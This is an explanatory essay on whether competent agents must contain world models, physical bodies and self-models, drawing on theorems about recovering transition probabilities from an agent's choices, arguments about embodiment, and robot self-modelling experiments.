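The environment has a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent, and transition probabilities that never change. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. A goal names states or actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, whose length is called its depth, and alternatives can be joined with "or". A maintenance robot's goal, for example, might be to either complete six repair steps in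 order or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

The agent is a policy that takes in the history and a goal and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about the agent, neither how it works inside nor whether its preferences are consistent. Older representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, assumed consistent preferences and showed that the agent behaves as if it had particular beliefs, but those beliefs could be quite wrong about the world. The newer theorem assumes competence instead and recovers the world's actual transition probabilities, to within a stated error.

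### Reading the model off the choices

Suppose that pulling a lever releases a ball with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to recover this number from the agent's choices alone. The observer gives the agent the goal of either ringing a bell and then getting at most k balls from ten pulls, or blowing a whistle and then getting more than k balls from ten pulls. The agent can't influence how many balls come out, so the best it can do is choose the first action that goes with the more likely result.

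With k = 2, the chance of at most two balls is 38% and the chance of more is 62%, so an optimal agent blows the whistle. With k = 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it rings the bell. The observer raises k from 0, sees the agent switch at k = 3, and divides 3 by the ten attempts to get 0.3. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers all the transition probabilities.

A less capable agent has some freedom about where to switch. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the other one, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. The observer's estimate is then between 0.2 and 0.4. This is less accurate, but the agent can't hide the probability completely without lowering its success rate.

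For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, because each pull adds two steps (reaching the lever and getting a particular result) and the bell or whistle adds one more. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/18), about 0.15. A hundred pulls make a goal of depth 201, and the limit falls to 0.048.

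Depth can make up for a poor success rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, still determines the probability to within 0.046 if it meets this low standard at depth 2,001. However, the bound is weak for rare events. If the lever jams once in a thousand pulls, the bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 is 0.0033, more than three times the probability, so such an agent might not have learned that the lever can jam.

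Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment tests the recovery method and doesn't show whether an agent built differently would also have had to learn a model.

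Another objection is that these goals are effectively questions about probabilities. Few animals or machines have any use for getting at most three balls in ten pulls, and an agent that answers questions about probabilities correctly will unsurprisingly have information about them. The objection has some force, but the proof needs only a small family of such goals, and an agent that could handle any goal up to a given depth would have to handle these too.

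### Why one-step goals are different

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no method could derive one from the agent's choices. An agent whose goals concern only the next state just has to know which action is most likely to bring that state about. If one lever releases a ball 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, it pulls the first. It would do the same if the figures were 30% and 20%, and could do the same if both levers worked equally well. Its choices are therefore compatible with any value between 0 and 1 for any single probability.

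When a task takes several steps, a ranking of actions is no longer enough. The maintenance robot has to compare its chance of completing a six-step repair with its chance of finding an engineer. Its chance of completing the repair is 74% if each step works 95% of the time, but only 12% if each step works 70% of the time.

The trolley controller can do without a model for another reason: it has only one goal. Nobody can ask it to bring the trolley to a different mark or to visit two marks in order, so its single number never has to support a comparison. The same goes for the mouse that learned one maze by Q-learning. "Model-free" describes how such an agent learns. If it learned to pursue a wide enough range of long goals by the same method, its policy would contain a model even if nobody had built one in.

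An agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer in a room always come on together. An agent that only has to bring about states in this room does not need to know which one triggers the other. If someone may cut the wire between them, it does. Richens and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

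### Random choices and hidden states

Two of these assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it sees its whole environment, look convenient. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both.

If an agent can choose at random, the result holds only when its failure rate δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the bell and the whistle succeeds exactly half the time, whatever the lever does, and that is always at least half of the best achievable chance. An agent with δ = 0.5 could therefore pass every test without knowing anything about the lever. Below that rate, the observer can see which alternative the agent favours and proceed as before, but the guarantee is weaker. For a hundred pulls with p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.074 rather than 0.048.

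Cifuentes acknowledges a limitation of the extension to hidden states, which is that the goals still refer to the true states of the world, even if the agent can't see them. An agent whose sensor always shows the same thing can reach the lever by wandering at random, since the goals have no deadline, but it will never find out whether it succeeded. To choose well between bell and whistle, it must still have the right probability, though it could not have learned that probability from anything it observes. If the goals referred to observations, this agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its sensor. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

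Cifuentes also simplifies the goals, which partly answers the complaint about quiz questions. The agent chooses between a run of balls and a run of failures. If the lever yields a ball with probability 0.3, the agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one ball (30%), but prefers one ball to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices alone show that the probability is between 0.276 and 0.318. For an optimal agent, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than under the earlier bound, and the agent must master far fewer goals.

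### What an agent must remember

Nayebi approaches hidden states differently, by asking the agent to predict its own observations. Each test specifies a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will follow. The bet doesn't affect the world. Regret is the gap between the agent's success rate and the best achievable rate, as a fraction of the best rate. If a result has an 80% chance and the agent bets against it a tenth of the time, it wins 74% of its bets instead of 80%, a regret of 7.5%. When the odds are nearly even, betting on the less likely outcome adds almost no regret. An agent with low regret therefore bets on the likelier outcome in most of the tests where the odds are clear.

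Suppose the lamp that the mouse saw at the entrance to the maze is right 80% of the time. The fork looks the same whichever way the lamp pointed, so a mouse that doesn't remember the lamp must bet the same way in both cases. It wins 80% of the time in one case and 20% in the other. Its regret is 0 in the first case and 75% in the second, an average of 37.5%, and tossing a coin gives the same average. If a mouse does better, its memory must differ between the two cases. This is the simplest instance of Nayebi's theorem on memory, which goes beyond the classical results by showing that a competent agent's memory must at least distinguish histories that call for confident, opposite predictions.

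The theorems require only low average regret, so the agent can fail badly on some tests and may also act at random. In the version for fully visible environments, where the bets concern the same kind of either-or goals, this weaker requirement means that the error bound no longer falls to zero as the goals get longer. With an average regret of 3%, part of the bound stays above 0.03 however long the goals become.

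Simple bets also show only whether a probability is above or below 50%, since an agent bets the same way at 60% as at 90%. To estimate the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between the test and a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds until the agent's choice changes. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. The theorems also assume that enough tests have clear odds in each direction. Otherwise, an agent could do well by always betting "yes" without knowing anything, like the greenhouse regulator with its shutters.

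A further corollary bears on states like hunger and fear. Suppose hawks hunt over a field in some weeks and not in others, and the field looks the same either way. If crossing it is safe in the quiet weeks and usually fatal in the others, an animal that predicts well must carry some record of which kind of week it is. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, which change how an animal behaves across many tasks at once, but limits the comparison to structure and makes no claim about what anything feels like. The proof establishes somewhat less than the comparison suggests, because it requires only that memory differ between the two kinds of week. A record of the date of the last hawk sighting would be enough, without a single state that affects everything the animal does.

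Nayebi also proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, and remember no more than the tests demand, must have the same memory states up to relabelling. One could be a mouse and the other a program, since what they must keep track of depends on the tests, not on what they are made of.

### The good regulator theorem reworked

Virgo and colleagues return to regulators and prove a theorem that covers all of them, but with a weaker notion of a model. A regulator can control its surroundings, as a thermostat does, or its own internal state, as an animal does when it regulates its body temperature. It counts as good if there is some set of acceptable combined states of regulator and environment that the pair never leaves once inside.

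Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heating off at 22 degrees and on at 20. Once the cycle is running, the room is at 20 or 21 whenever the heating is on and at 21 or 22 whenever it is off, so an observer can treat "on" and "off" as the thermostat's beliefs that the temperature is in those ranges. These beliefs change as a reasoner's should. From "20 or 21", a step of heating leads to "21 or 22", and a reading of 22 rules out 21. The heating then switches off, and "off" means "21 or 22", which is less precise than the evidence allows but consistent with it.

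Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Conversely, if such an interpretation works and the attributed beliefs always imply that all is well, the system is a good regulator. But the interpretation may be empty. A doorstop has one state and keeps the door open, so an observer may credit it with the permanent belief that everything is in order. The theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective who rules out suspects one by one, whose beliefs change with the evidence and affect what happens next. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They see the model as part of a stance that an observer takes towards a system, in the spirit of Dennett.

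Ruffini measures information instead, without relying on an observer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print the temperature record of a room that stays at 20 degrees all year, but an unheated room's record follows the weather and needs a long one. Ruffini calls a regulator good if the record is simpler with the regulator on than with it off, and writes Δ for the reduction in bits. The regulator contains a model if knowing its program shortens the shortest description of the world, and M is the number of bits by which it does so.

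The main theorem assumes that shorter programs have a higher prior probability. Given the record, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator is then at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where Δ is the number of bits that regulation saves and M is the number of bits the regulator shares with the world. If Δ is 20 and M is 5, the factor is 2⁻¹⁵, about 1 in 33,000. A large saving is therefore evidence against explanations in which the regulator shares little information with its world.

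The theorem establishes only what is probable under one particular prior, so exceptions are possible. The greenhouse shutters are one, because they turn a complicated record into a trivial one yet carry almost no information about the weather. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so anyone applying the theorem would have to approximate it with ordinary compression.

### What "contains a model" means

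The theorems all connect success with a model, but they attach different meanings to both words.

| Result | What counts as success | What the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The most predictable outcomes possible | One fixed response to each state |
| Francis and Wonham | Exact cancellation of a type of disturbance | A working copy of what generates the disturbance |
| Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes | Near-best results on many goals with several steps | Probabilities that an observer can calculate from the agent's choices |
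| Nayebi | Low average regret on bets about the future | Distinctions in memory, and probabilities that an observer can calculate from bets |
| Virgo and colleagues | Staying within acceptable states | Beliefs that an observer may attribute |
| Ruffini | A simpler record than without the regulator | Information that regulator and world share |

Only Francis and Wonham identify a mechanism, a part of the controller that behaves like the thing it models. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. By their theorem, a vast table listing the right action for every goal and history would count as containing a model, because an observer could calculate the probabilities from it, even though no part of the table predicts anything. To find out whether a real system makes predictions, researchers have to look inside it. In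 neural networks, they locate features that seem to represent the state of the world, such as the position in a board game, and change them to see whether the network then acts as if the world had changed.

The results of Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes and Nayebi matter most for what a capable goal-pursuer needs, because they start from competence at a range of tasks. The beliefs that Virgo and colleagues describe can also be attributed to a doorstop, so they can't distinguish a capable agent from an inert one. The internal model principle is well established but applies to a narrow kind of task.

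These results show that a capable agent needs information about what its actions lead to and about any hidden fact that changes what it should expect. The amount of information needed grows with the length and variety of its goals. If the states include a battery or a limb, the information must cover those too, though whether the model must describe the agent itself is a separate question. The results don't show that the agent needs a body, feelings or fear, and the states could be market prices instead of physical locations.

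The main theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out death. They mention the risk of death as one reason an agent might have to succeed at the first attempt, and so need a model before it acts. A spacecraft with fuel for a single landing also has to succeed at the first attempt.

The theorems assume that the agent is competent and do not explain how it could acquire the information, so they are compatible with the view that only a body can supply it.

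## A physical body

A body could be what gives a capable agent its information about the world, as it does for every animal. But people who say that intelligence needs a body may be making any of three claims, which call for different evidence:

- The body claim: a goal-pursuer needs a physical body of its own, with which it senses and moves.
- The channel claim: it needs some way to act on a world and observe the results, and a keyboard and a screen may be enough.
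- The history claim: it needs bodily experience somewhere behind its concepts, but the experience may be other people's.

A simulated mouse that learns a simulated maze has a channel but no body and no bodily history. A program that predicts text and never acts has only a history, which comes from the people who wrote the text. A newly built robot has a body and a channel before it has any history. If the body claim is true, so is the channel claim, because a body is one kind of channel. The reverse doesn't follow, and several well-known arguments for the body claim support only the channel claim.

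### Using the world as its own model

*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) starts from the failures of early mobile robots. Robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, used the model to plan, and then carried out the plan. Although researchers specially prepared the rooms and kept them mostly still, the robots were extremely slow and used most of their computing for perception and model-building. Stanford's Cart failed when the sun moved, because the shifting shadows caused errors in its estimate of its own position.

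Brooks's first robot, Allen, continually read its sensors instead of consulting a stored map. By his account, it did better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, although the two had different sensors. Brooks (1991) reports in *Intelligence Without Representation* that his group's robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices. He reasoned that a stored model soon goes out of date in a changing room, and that an agent does not need to store what it can sense when needed. Many simple responses to sensor readings, running in parallel, can then produce competent behaviour.

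But an agent can look up only what is already the case. The mouse at the fork can't see the cheese, and no sensor can show it what would happen on a route it hasn't taken. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that does well at enough long goals must have that information. Brooks's reasoning also doesn't depend on having a physical body. One program he cites in support, Pengi, existed only in a computer, where it played a video game. It kept track of "the bee that is chasing me now" instead of giving each bee a permanent label.

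Brooks also gives two reasons for a physical body. The first is that researchers can fool themselves with a simulation that is easier than the real world, whereas real-world tests expose every weakness. This is good advice for testing robots, but it concerns what researchers can know, and a system could be intelligent before anyone had tested it. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, points out that operating systems and databases are also real environments, and cheaper to experiment in. An agent that deletes the wrong file has made a real mistake. Brooks's second reason is that symbols inside a system have no meaning until something physical connects them to the world.

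### Symbol grounding and bodily know-how

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, which is the question of how symbols get their meaning. Suppose someone who knows no Hungarian has only a Hungarian dictionary with Hungarian definitions. Looking up *ló* leads only to more Hungarian words. The reader could learn which words go together without ever finding out that *ló* means horse. More definitions wouldn't help, so some words must connect to things in another way. People make the connection by seeing, touching and using things. Concluding that a system without a body has only meaningless symbols requires the further assumption that no other connection would work.

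Some words can be tied to their meanings without a body. An agent working in a file system, for example, can issue the command "delete" and check that the file has gone. Words like "heavy" and "wet" are harder to ground this way. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes among grounding through sensing and moving, grounding through reliable information channels, and grounding through membership of a community that gives and asks for reasons. A weather station can link the word "rain" to rain through reliable readings, without feeling the drops. The grounding problem therefore shows that a system needs a channel to whatever its symbols are about, and that it needs a body only where nothing else can provide that channel.

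The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), used skilled action to argue that intelligence needs a body. An experienced driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes at once, expecting a child. A rule book could say "brake for balls", but the driver would need a second rule for when the first applies, since a ball behind a fence doesn't matter, then a third rule for applying the second, and so on. Dreyfus held that people escape this regress because their bodies and needs make some things stand out as important before any reasoning starts, and that a machine with rules but no body has nothing to stop it.

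This is a serious problem for machines that follow written rules, the kind Dreyfus first criticized. But a trained neural network also responds to a situation without consulting rules. AlphaZero's network proposes a chess move instantly, based on the features of the position that mattered in past wins and losses. Training can therefore stop the regress too, so the body is one source of know-how among others.

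### Recent arguments for a body

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for generally intelligent agents, though it may not be sufficient. One reason it gives is that every agreed example of intelligence has a body, but this is weak evidence because natural selection produces only organisms with bodies. Another is the continuity between complex behaviour in octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and the more advanced behaviour of people. This continuity is evidence of how human intelligence arose, but much weaker evidence of what another kind of intelligence would need.

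*NeuroAI and Beyond* also describes intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. A machine that plans well but doesn't reproduce falls short of that standard. The paper allows that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and suggests that embodiment may lead to the "actual" kind. For goal pursuit, this distinction matters only if the simulated kind can't reach some goal. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is more cautious. It finds convergent evidence that human concepts rest on sensing and moving, but judges that the claim about all disembodied systems goes beyond that evidence.

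In *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) call embodied AI the necessary next step towards general intelligence. They argue that language models trained on fixed datasets don't care about the truth and can't seek out information they lack. Their best evidence is a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten controlled the carousel and the other only watched, but both received the same visual input. Only the kittens that controlled the carousel developed normal vision.

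The experiment is good evidence that acting matters in addition to seeing. It can't support the body claim, because both kittens had bodies and differed in whether their own movements changed what they saw. Paolo and colleagues define embodiment broadly enough to include a network router that learns from the traffic it manages, so their position is close to the channel claim. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, list embodiment among the problems that language models must overcome to reach human-level intelligence. They broaden the term differently, by including subjective experience, which sensing and moving don't obviously require.

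Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, defines having a body and being embodied more carefully. A thing has a body if it is physical and can sense the external world, and it is embodied if it can also directly control some object there. Its parts need not touch, so a completely paralysed person who steers a distant machine through a brain interface counts as embodied.

According to Miller, an agent acts with an expectation of what will happen and compares the outcome with that expectation. Someone who has never had a sensation can't do this, because they couldn't tell one attempted movement from another. A dreamer can't do it either, because the dream comes entirely from the dreamer's own mind and provides no independent outcome to check against. But a brain in a vat connected to a simulated world can, because what happens in the simulation may differ from what the brain expected. Miller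 therefore concludes that agency requires only a sense of embodiment, but that an actual body gives an agent control over the physical world and thus a high level of agency.

Even requiring a sense of embodiment seems too strong. The brain in the vat can learn from its mistakes because it doesn't control the simulation, whether or not it believes it has a body. Similarly, a program that trades shares can predict that a price will rise and then detect that it fell, without any beliefs about bodies.

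Miller also makes a practical case for a body. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained on more than 160,000 stored games and then played millions against itself, while Lee could have played no more than 50,000 in his life. Another program learned the video game Breakout but struggled when someone moved the paddle up the screen, a change that people adapted to very quickly. Miller argues that the people were still using the same hands and eyes, whereas for the program the change was like a person having to control their own hand from a metre away. A constant set of controls may well help an agent carry skills from one task to another, but a program without a body can have one too if it does everything through one keyboard and one screen.

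### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence does not need a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as tying symbols consistently to things outside the symbols. They examine five published definitions of intelligence, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They argue that an agent satisfies all five if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience, and that none of these properties requires a body.

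Motivation requires a ranking of situations as better or worse. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking and must get one from outside, for example from people marking which of two answers they prefer. Ma and Narayanan regard survival as one long and difficult goal among others. They think the physical world produces intelligence because it is rich, changeable and responsive, and that a digital world could be all three.

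Prediction needs neither a body nor grounding, since language models learn to predict text from its statistics alone. To understand causes, an agent has to act and see what changes, but it can do that in any environment with consistent rules. Ma and Narayanan argue that learning from experience doesn't need a body either, citing decades of reinforcement learning, including programs that play chess and Go better than any human.

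Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence is too easy to satisfy. A simulated mouse that plans its way through a simulated maze has a reward, predicts where each turn leads, observes the effects of its own moves and learns from them. It has all four properties to some degree, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Ma and Narayanan make a good case that none of the four properties on its own requires a body. Someone could accept this and still hold that only life in a body develops them far enough, or across enough kinds of task, for general intelligence.

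Ma and Narayanan offer a thought experiment meant to supply this breadth. They imagine a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Its task is to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or small programs, compare what each line of work earns, and expand the one that earns the most. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past checks that block bots, but only on the model's instructions, and all the ideas come from the model.

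The human gives the agent significant help by providing a legal identity and doing physical tasks. But a person who had lost the use of their hands could run a business through an assistant in much the same way, and nobody would credit the assistant with the strategy. A bigger weakness is that Ma and Narayanan assume an optimally built agent with practically free computing and energy. This assumption makes a general agent without a body easy to imagine, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build one.

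Ma and Narayanan consider the objection that digital environments carry too little information. People have what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which comes from physical experience and which they can't put into words. Ma and Narayanan reply that a computer can record a continuous signal without loss if it samples at more than twice the signal's highest frequency, and that human senses have limited resolution. Their reply addresses precision but not tacit knowledge, because hardly anyone writes down how hard to grip an egg, even though a computer could store the figure precisely. Sensors could measure the grip, but someone would have to place them where people's hands are.

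Ma and Narayanan partly concede this. They think a system could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, but only very inefficiently, and that a body may be the only tractable way. They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. So they hold that intelligence as such doesn't require a body, even if skill with physical things requires one in practice.

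### Whether movement is what matters

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, think that robot enthusiasts overrate movement, because choosing where to move in a room is no different in principle from choosing what to write next. Moving around lets a robot choose its own observations, which may help it work out causes faster, but they argue that a program without a body could work out the same causes from a large enough dataset. This is true only if the dataset includes interventions, such as someone cutting the wire between a lamp and a buzzer that always come on together.

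Beaulieu and Kriegman distinguish a living body by its ability to keep rebuilding itself and to come to sense things it couldn't sense before. An image classifier won't become sensitive to temperature unless somebody designs it to, even if that would improve its classifications. They contrast this with metal circuits that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew by electrochemical deposition. Pask supplied energy for further growth only where a circuit's output showed some response to sound, and the resulting circuits detected vibration, though he had designed no component to do so. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program that took part in its own design and upkeep could be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

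Pask decided that the circuits should detect sound, so they gained a new sense but did not determine its purpose. Even so, the argument weakens the claim that goal-directed intelligence needs a body, because it implies that an ordinary robot lacks whatever is special about animal bodies. It changes the requirement from having a body to maintaining one, and the question becomes whether goals depend on self-maintenance. In *Narrow and general intelligence*, an editorial for a collection of research papers, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) report that many of the editors attribute the breadth of human intelligence to the need to keep a living body's internal conditions stable. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) likewise defines an agent so that it can be virtual, then explains what embodiment adds in terms of time and death.

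### Software agents and robots

Alan Turing expected machines without bodies to do best at games and codebreaking because, as Brooks recounts, these need little contact with the outside world. In 1948 Turing thought that learning a language would depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible for them. Machines have since learned at least to use language fluently without either. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which language models passed the Turing test, which measures whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a human's.

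Long tasks are harder than conversation because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error 37% of the time. If it can observe its results and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, the figure rises to 90%. A software agent can do this without a body, as long as it has a channel through which to run its program, read the error message and change the code. Ma and Narayanan cite several systems in which language models performed significantly better when they were given tools and could alternate between reasoning and acting.

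Programmers now give whole jobs to agents of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with the view that goal-directed intelligence needs a physical body. But software is a favourable test, because a program usually passes or fails its checks within minutes, whereas someone who opens a shop may wait a year to find out whether the location was a mistake. The length of the programming tasks an agent can finish is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

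Ma and Narayanan accept Moravec's paradox, which is that computers handle chess and mathematics fairly easily but need enormous computation for things people find effortless, such as grasping an object. Robots have bodies and still struggle with grasping, so a body alone does not provide physical skill. Robots have also coped less well with damage than animals have. The robots that Beaulieu and Kriegman describe could change the shape of their remaining parts or reattach lost ones, but they could not grow new ones.

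The machines that pursue the widest range of goals work mainly with text, images and code. If general intelligence depended on having a body, robots would probably pursue the widest range instead. Engineers who want a more versatile robot often start with a model trained on such data and then teach it to control the robot, an approach known as vision-language-action modelling. The robot gets much of its general knowledge from a system that never had a body.

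### Borrowed embodiment

A defender of embodiment can fairly reply that people with bodies wrote the text language models are trained on. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that humans did the difficult work of connecting words to things, by perceiving, acting and living together, and that language models operate on the result. It calls this epistemic parasitism. *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (2026) attributes a similar idea, "inherited phenomenology", to Alexander Bie and Mark Grimshaw-Aagaard. On their view, training data contain classifications and concepts that human embodiment has shaped.

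Text conveys some parts of this experience better than others. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares concepts to entries in a codebook. A model trained on text can recover which entries are similar and how they combine, but not what they contain. The human parallel is people born blind, who learn from language how animals look. Their knowledge agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions but diverges on colour. The parallel is imperfect because people born blind have touch, hearing and a body to help them make sense of the descriptions.

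People disagree about whether a model that learns in this way understands anything. *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes exchanges with ChatGPT, compares the program to a dictionary, which has no experience of the world but can explain words to readers who have it. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that grounding an expression doesn't require first-hand experience, but that communication depends on a common framework of embodiment. The dispute matters less for goal pursuit than it might seem, because an agent that uses the word "hot" well enough to stop a server from overheating has what its goal requires, whether or not the word means the same to it as to a person.

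The reply about borrowing supports the history claim but not the body claim, because a system that succeeds by using other people's bodily experience still succeeds without a body of its own. The reply also slightly weakens the channel claim, since text records what happened when people acted, and a reader can learn from their mistakes.

Agents that learn by self-play, without human examples, allow a direct test of the history claim. AlphaGo first trained on human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random moves. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It learned to estimate which positions were strong from its own wins and losses, without drawing on anyone's bodily experience.

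Pursuing a goal, even at a superhuman level, doesn't require a bodily history. People with bodies invented Go, but the rule that a surrounded group of stones comes off the board contains nothing about how anything feels or how much it weighs. A computer could generate the rules of a new game at random, and an agent could learn that game by self-play too.

The history claim is more plausible for goals that involve people. An agent that has to make a hospital patient comfortable needs to know about pain, cold and tiredness, and human text is a readily available source of that knowledge. AlphaGo Zero could do without human examples because it had a perfect simulator of Go, in which it could lose millions of games without harm. Nobody has a perfect simulator of a hospital, so an agent that learned there by trial and error would have to practise on real patients and could harm them.

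## A model of oneself

A capable agent needs information about what its actions lead to, and the results depend partly on the agent. A removal man carrying a wardrobe upstairs uses four kinds of knowledge about himself:

- Body and actuators: how long his arms are and how hard they pull. (An actuator is any part that turns a command into movement, such as a muscle or a motor.)
- Abilities: he can manage a wardrobe but not a piano.
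- Future choices: he will want to stop at the second landing, so he checks that there is room there to put the wardrobe down.
- Story: he has been with the firm for ten years, and he promised the customer he would finish by noon.

Each of these is a self-model, and a goal-pursuer might need one without needing the others.

Reinforcement learning usually treats an agent's arms as part of its environment, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to a weak arm just as it does to a steep staircase. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to describe its arms separately from the stairs, let alone to regard them as its own.

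### An actuator of unknown strength

The trolley controller u = −0.618x is optimal if an action of size u moves the trolley by exactly u. Suppose the motor's true strength is b, so that the same action moves the trolley by bu. The next distance is then

x + b(−0.618x) = (1 − 0.618b)x

| True strength b | Factor per step | Path from x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.9, 4.8, 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 3.8, 1.5, 0.6 |
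| 3 | −0.85 | −8.5, 7.3, −6.2 |
| 4 | −1.47 | −14.7, 21.7, −31.9 |
| −1 (wires reversed) | 1.62 | 16.2, 26.2, 42.4 |

The trolley settles at the mark only if the factor is between −1 and 1, which means that b must be between 0 and 3.24. Within that range, feedback compensates for the controller's wrong estimate of its motor's strength, because each new reading includes the result of the last push. With a motor of half the expected strength, the total cost from x = 10 is 264, about 3% more than the 256 for a controller designed for that motor. A motor of four times the expected strength sends the trolley further from the mark at every step, and so does a motor of any strength with its wires reversed.

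Late readings shrink this tolerance. If each reading arrives one step late, the controller reacts to where the trolley was, and the trolley settles only if b is below 1.62. A model of the actuator restores most of the lost tolerance. The controller takes the old reading, adds the movement it expects from the push it has made since, and acts on the sum. If it assumes that b is 1, the trolley settles for any true b up to 2.62. Animals face the same problem of delay whenever they move fast, because signals from a limb take time to reach the brain.

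The controller could also learn b, the single number that makes up its whole self-model, from one action. With b = 4, its first push of −6.18 moves the trolley by −24.7, and dividing the movement by the push gives 4. The best rule for that strength is u = −0.236x, which takes the trolley from −14.7 to −0.8 in one step.

The internal model principle doesn't require this number, because the controller has to model only what disturbs it. This is true of both the classical version and the one that Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*.

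### Robots that learn their own bodies

A legged robot's self-model needs many more numbers. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson had a four-legged robot work out its own shape. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no description of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated fifteen candidate models that might explain the reading. It then looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because the result would best separate good models from bad ones. After sixteen movements, it used the best model to find a way of walking, which it then carried out.

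The experimenters then removed the lower part of one leg. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) explains that, in this method, the robot detects that its readings no longer fit the model, finds the damage through further test movements, and uses the corrected model to learn a new gait. The robot had the advantage of making most of its mistakes in simulation. It ran about 250,000 simulations for its sixteen real movements, whereas a four-legged robot in a 2004 experiment, which learned directly from its own walking, needed three hours. The robot worked out its own layout less often when it moved at random instead of choosing its movements well. The method was limited because, after the damage, the robot kept its old layout and only re-estimated the lengths of its limbs.

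Later robots learned their shape from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a model that predicts, for any joint position, whether the robot's body occupies a given point in space. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, and the robot used it to plan movements and locate damage. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) obtains a three-dimensional self-model from two-dimensional video. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) models the axes along which the joints move.

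*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes a robot with twelve motors and a single camera pointed at the ground. The robot's self-model takes five recent pictures and a possible movement, and predicts how the robot's position and orientation will change. About five times a second, the robot tests a hundred movements in the model and performs the one with the best predicted result.

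Hu and colleagues then fitted a hind leg whose last segment they had cut in half, and the robot veered to the right. It could detect the fault because its real movement no longer matched its self-model's prediction. A separate network measured the real movement from the pictures alone. Without an independent check like this, the robot would have had nothing to correct its self-model against. After about 30 minutes of random movement, which supplied 7,000 steps of data to retrain the model, the robot walked forward again.

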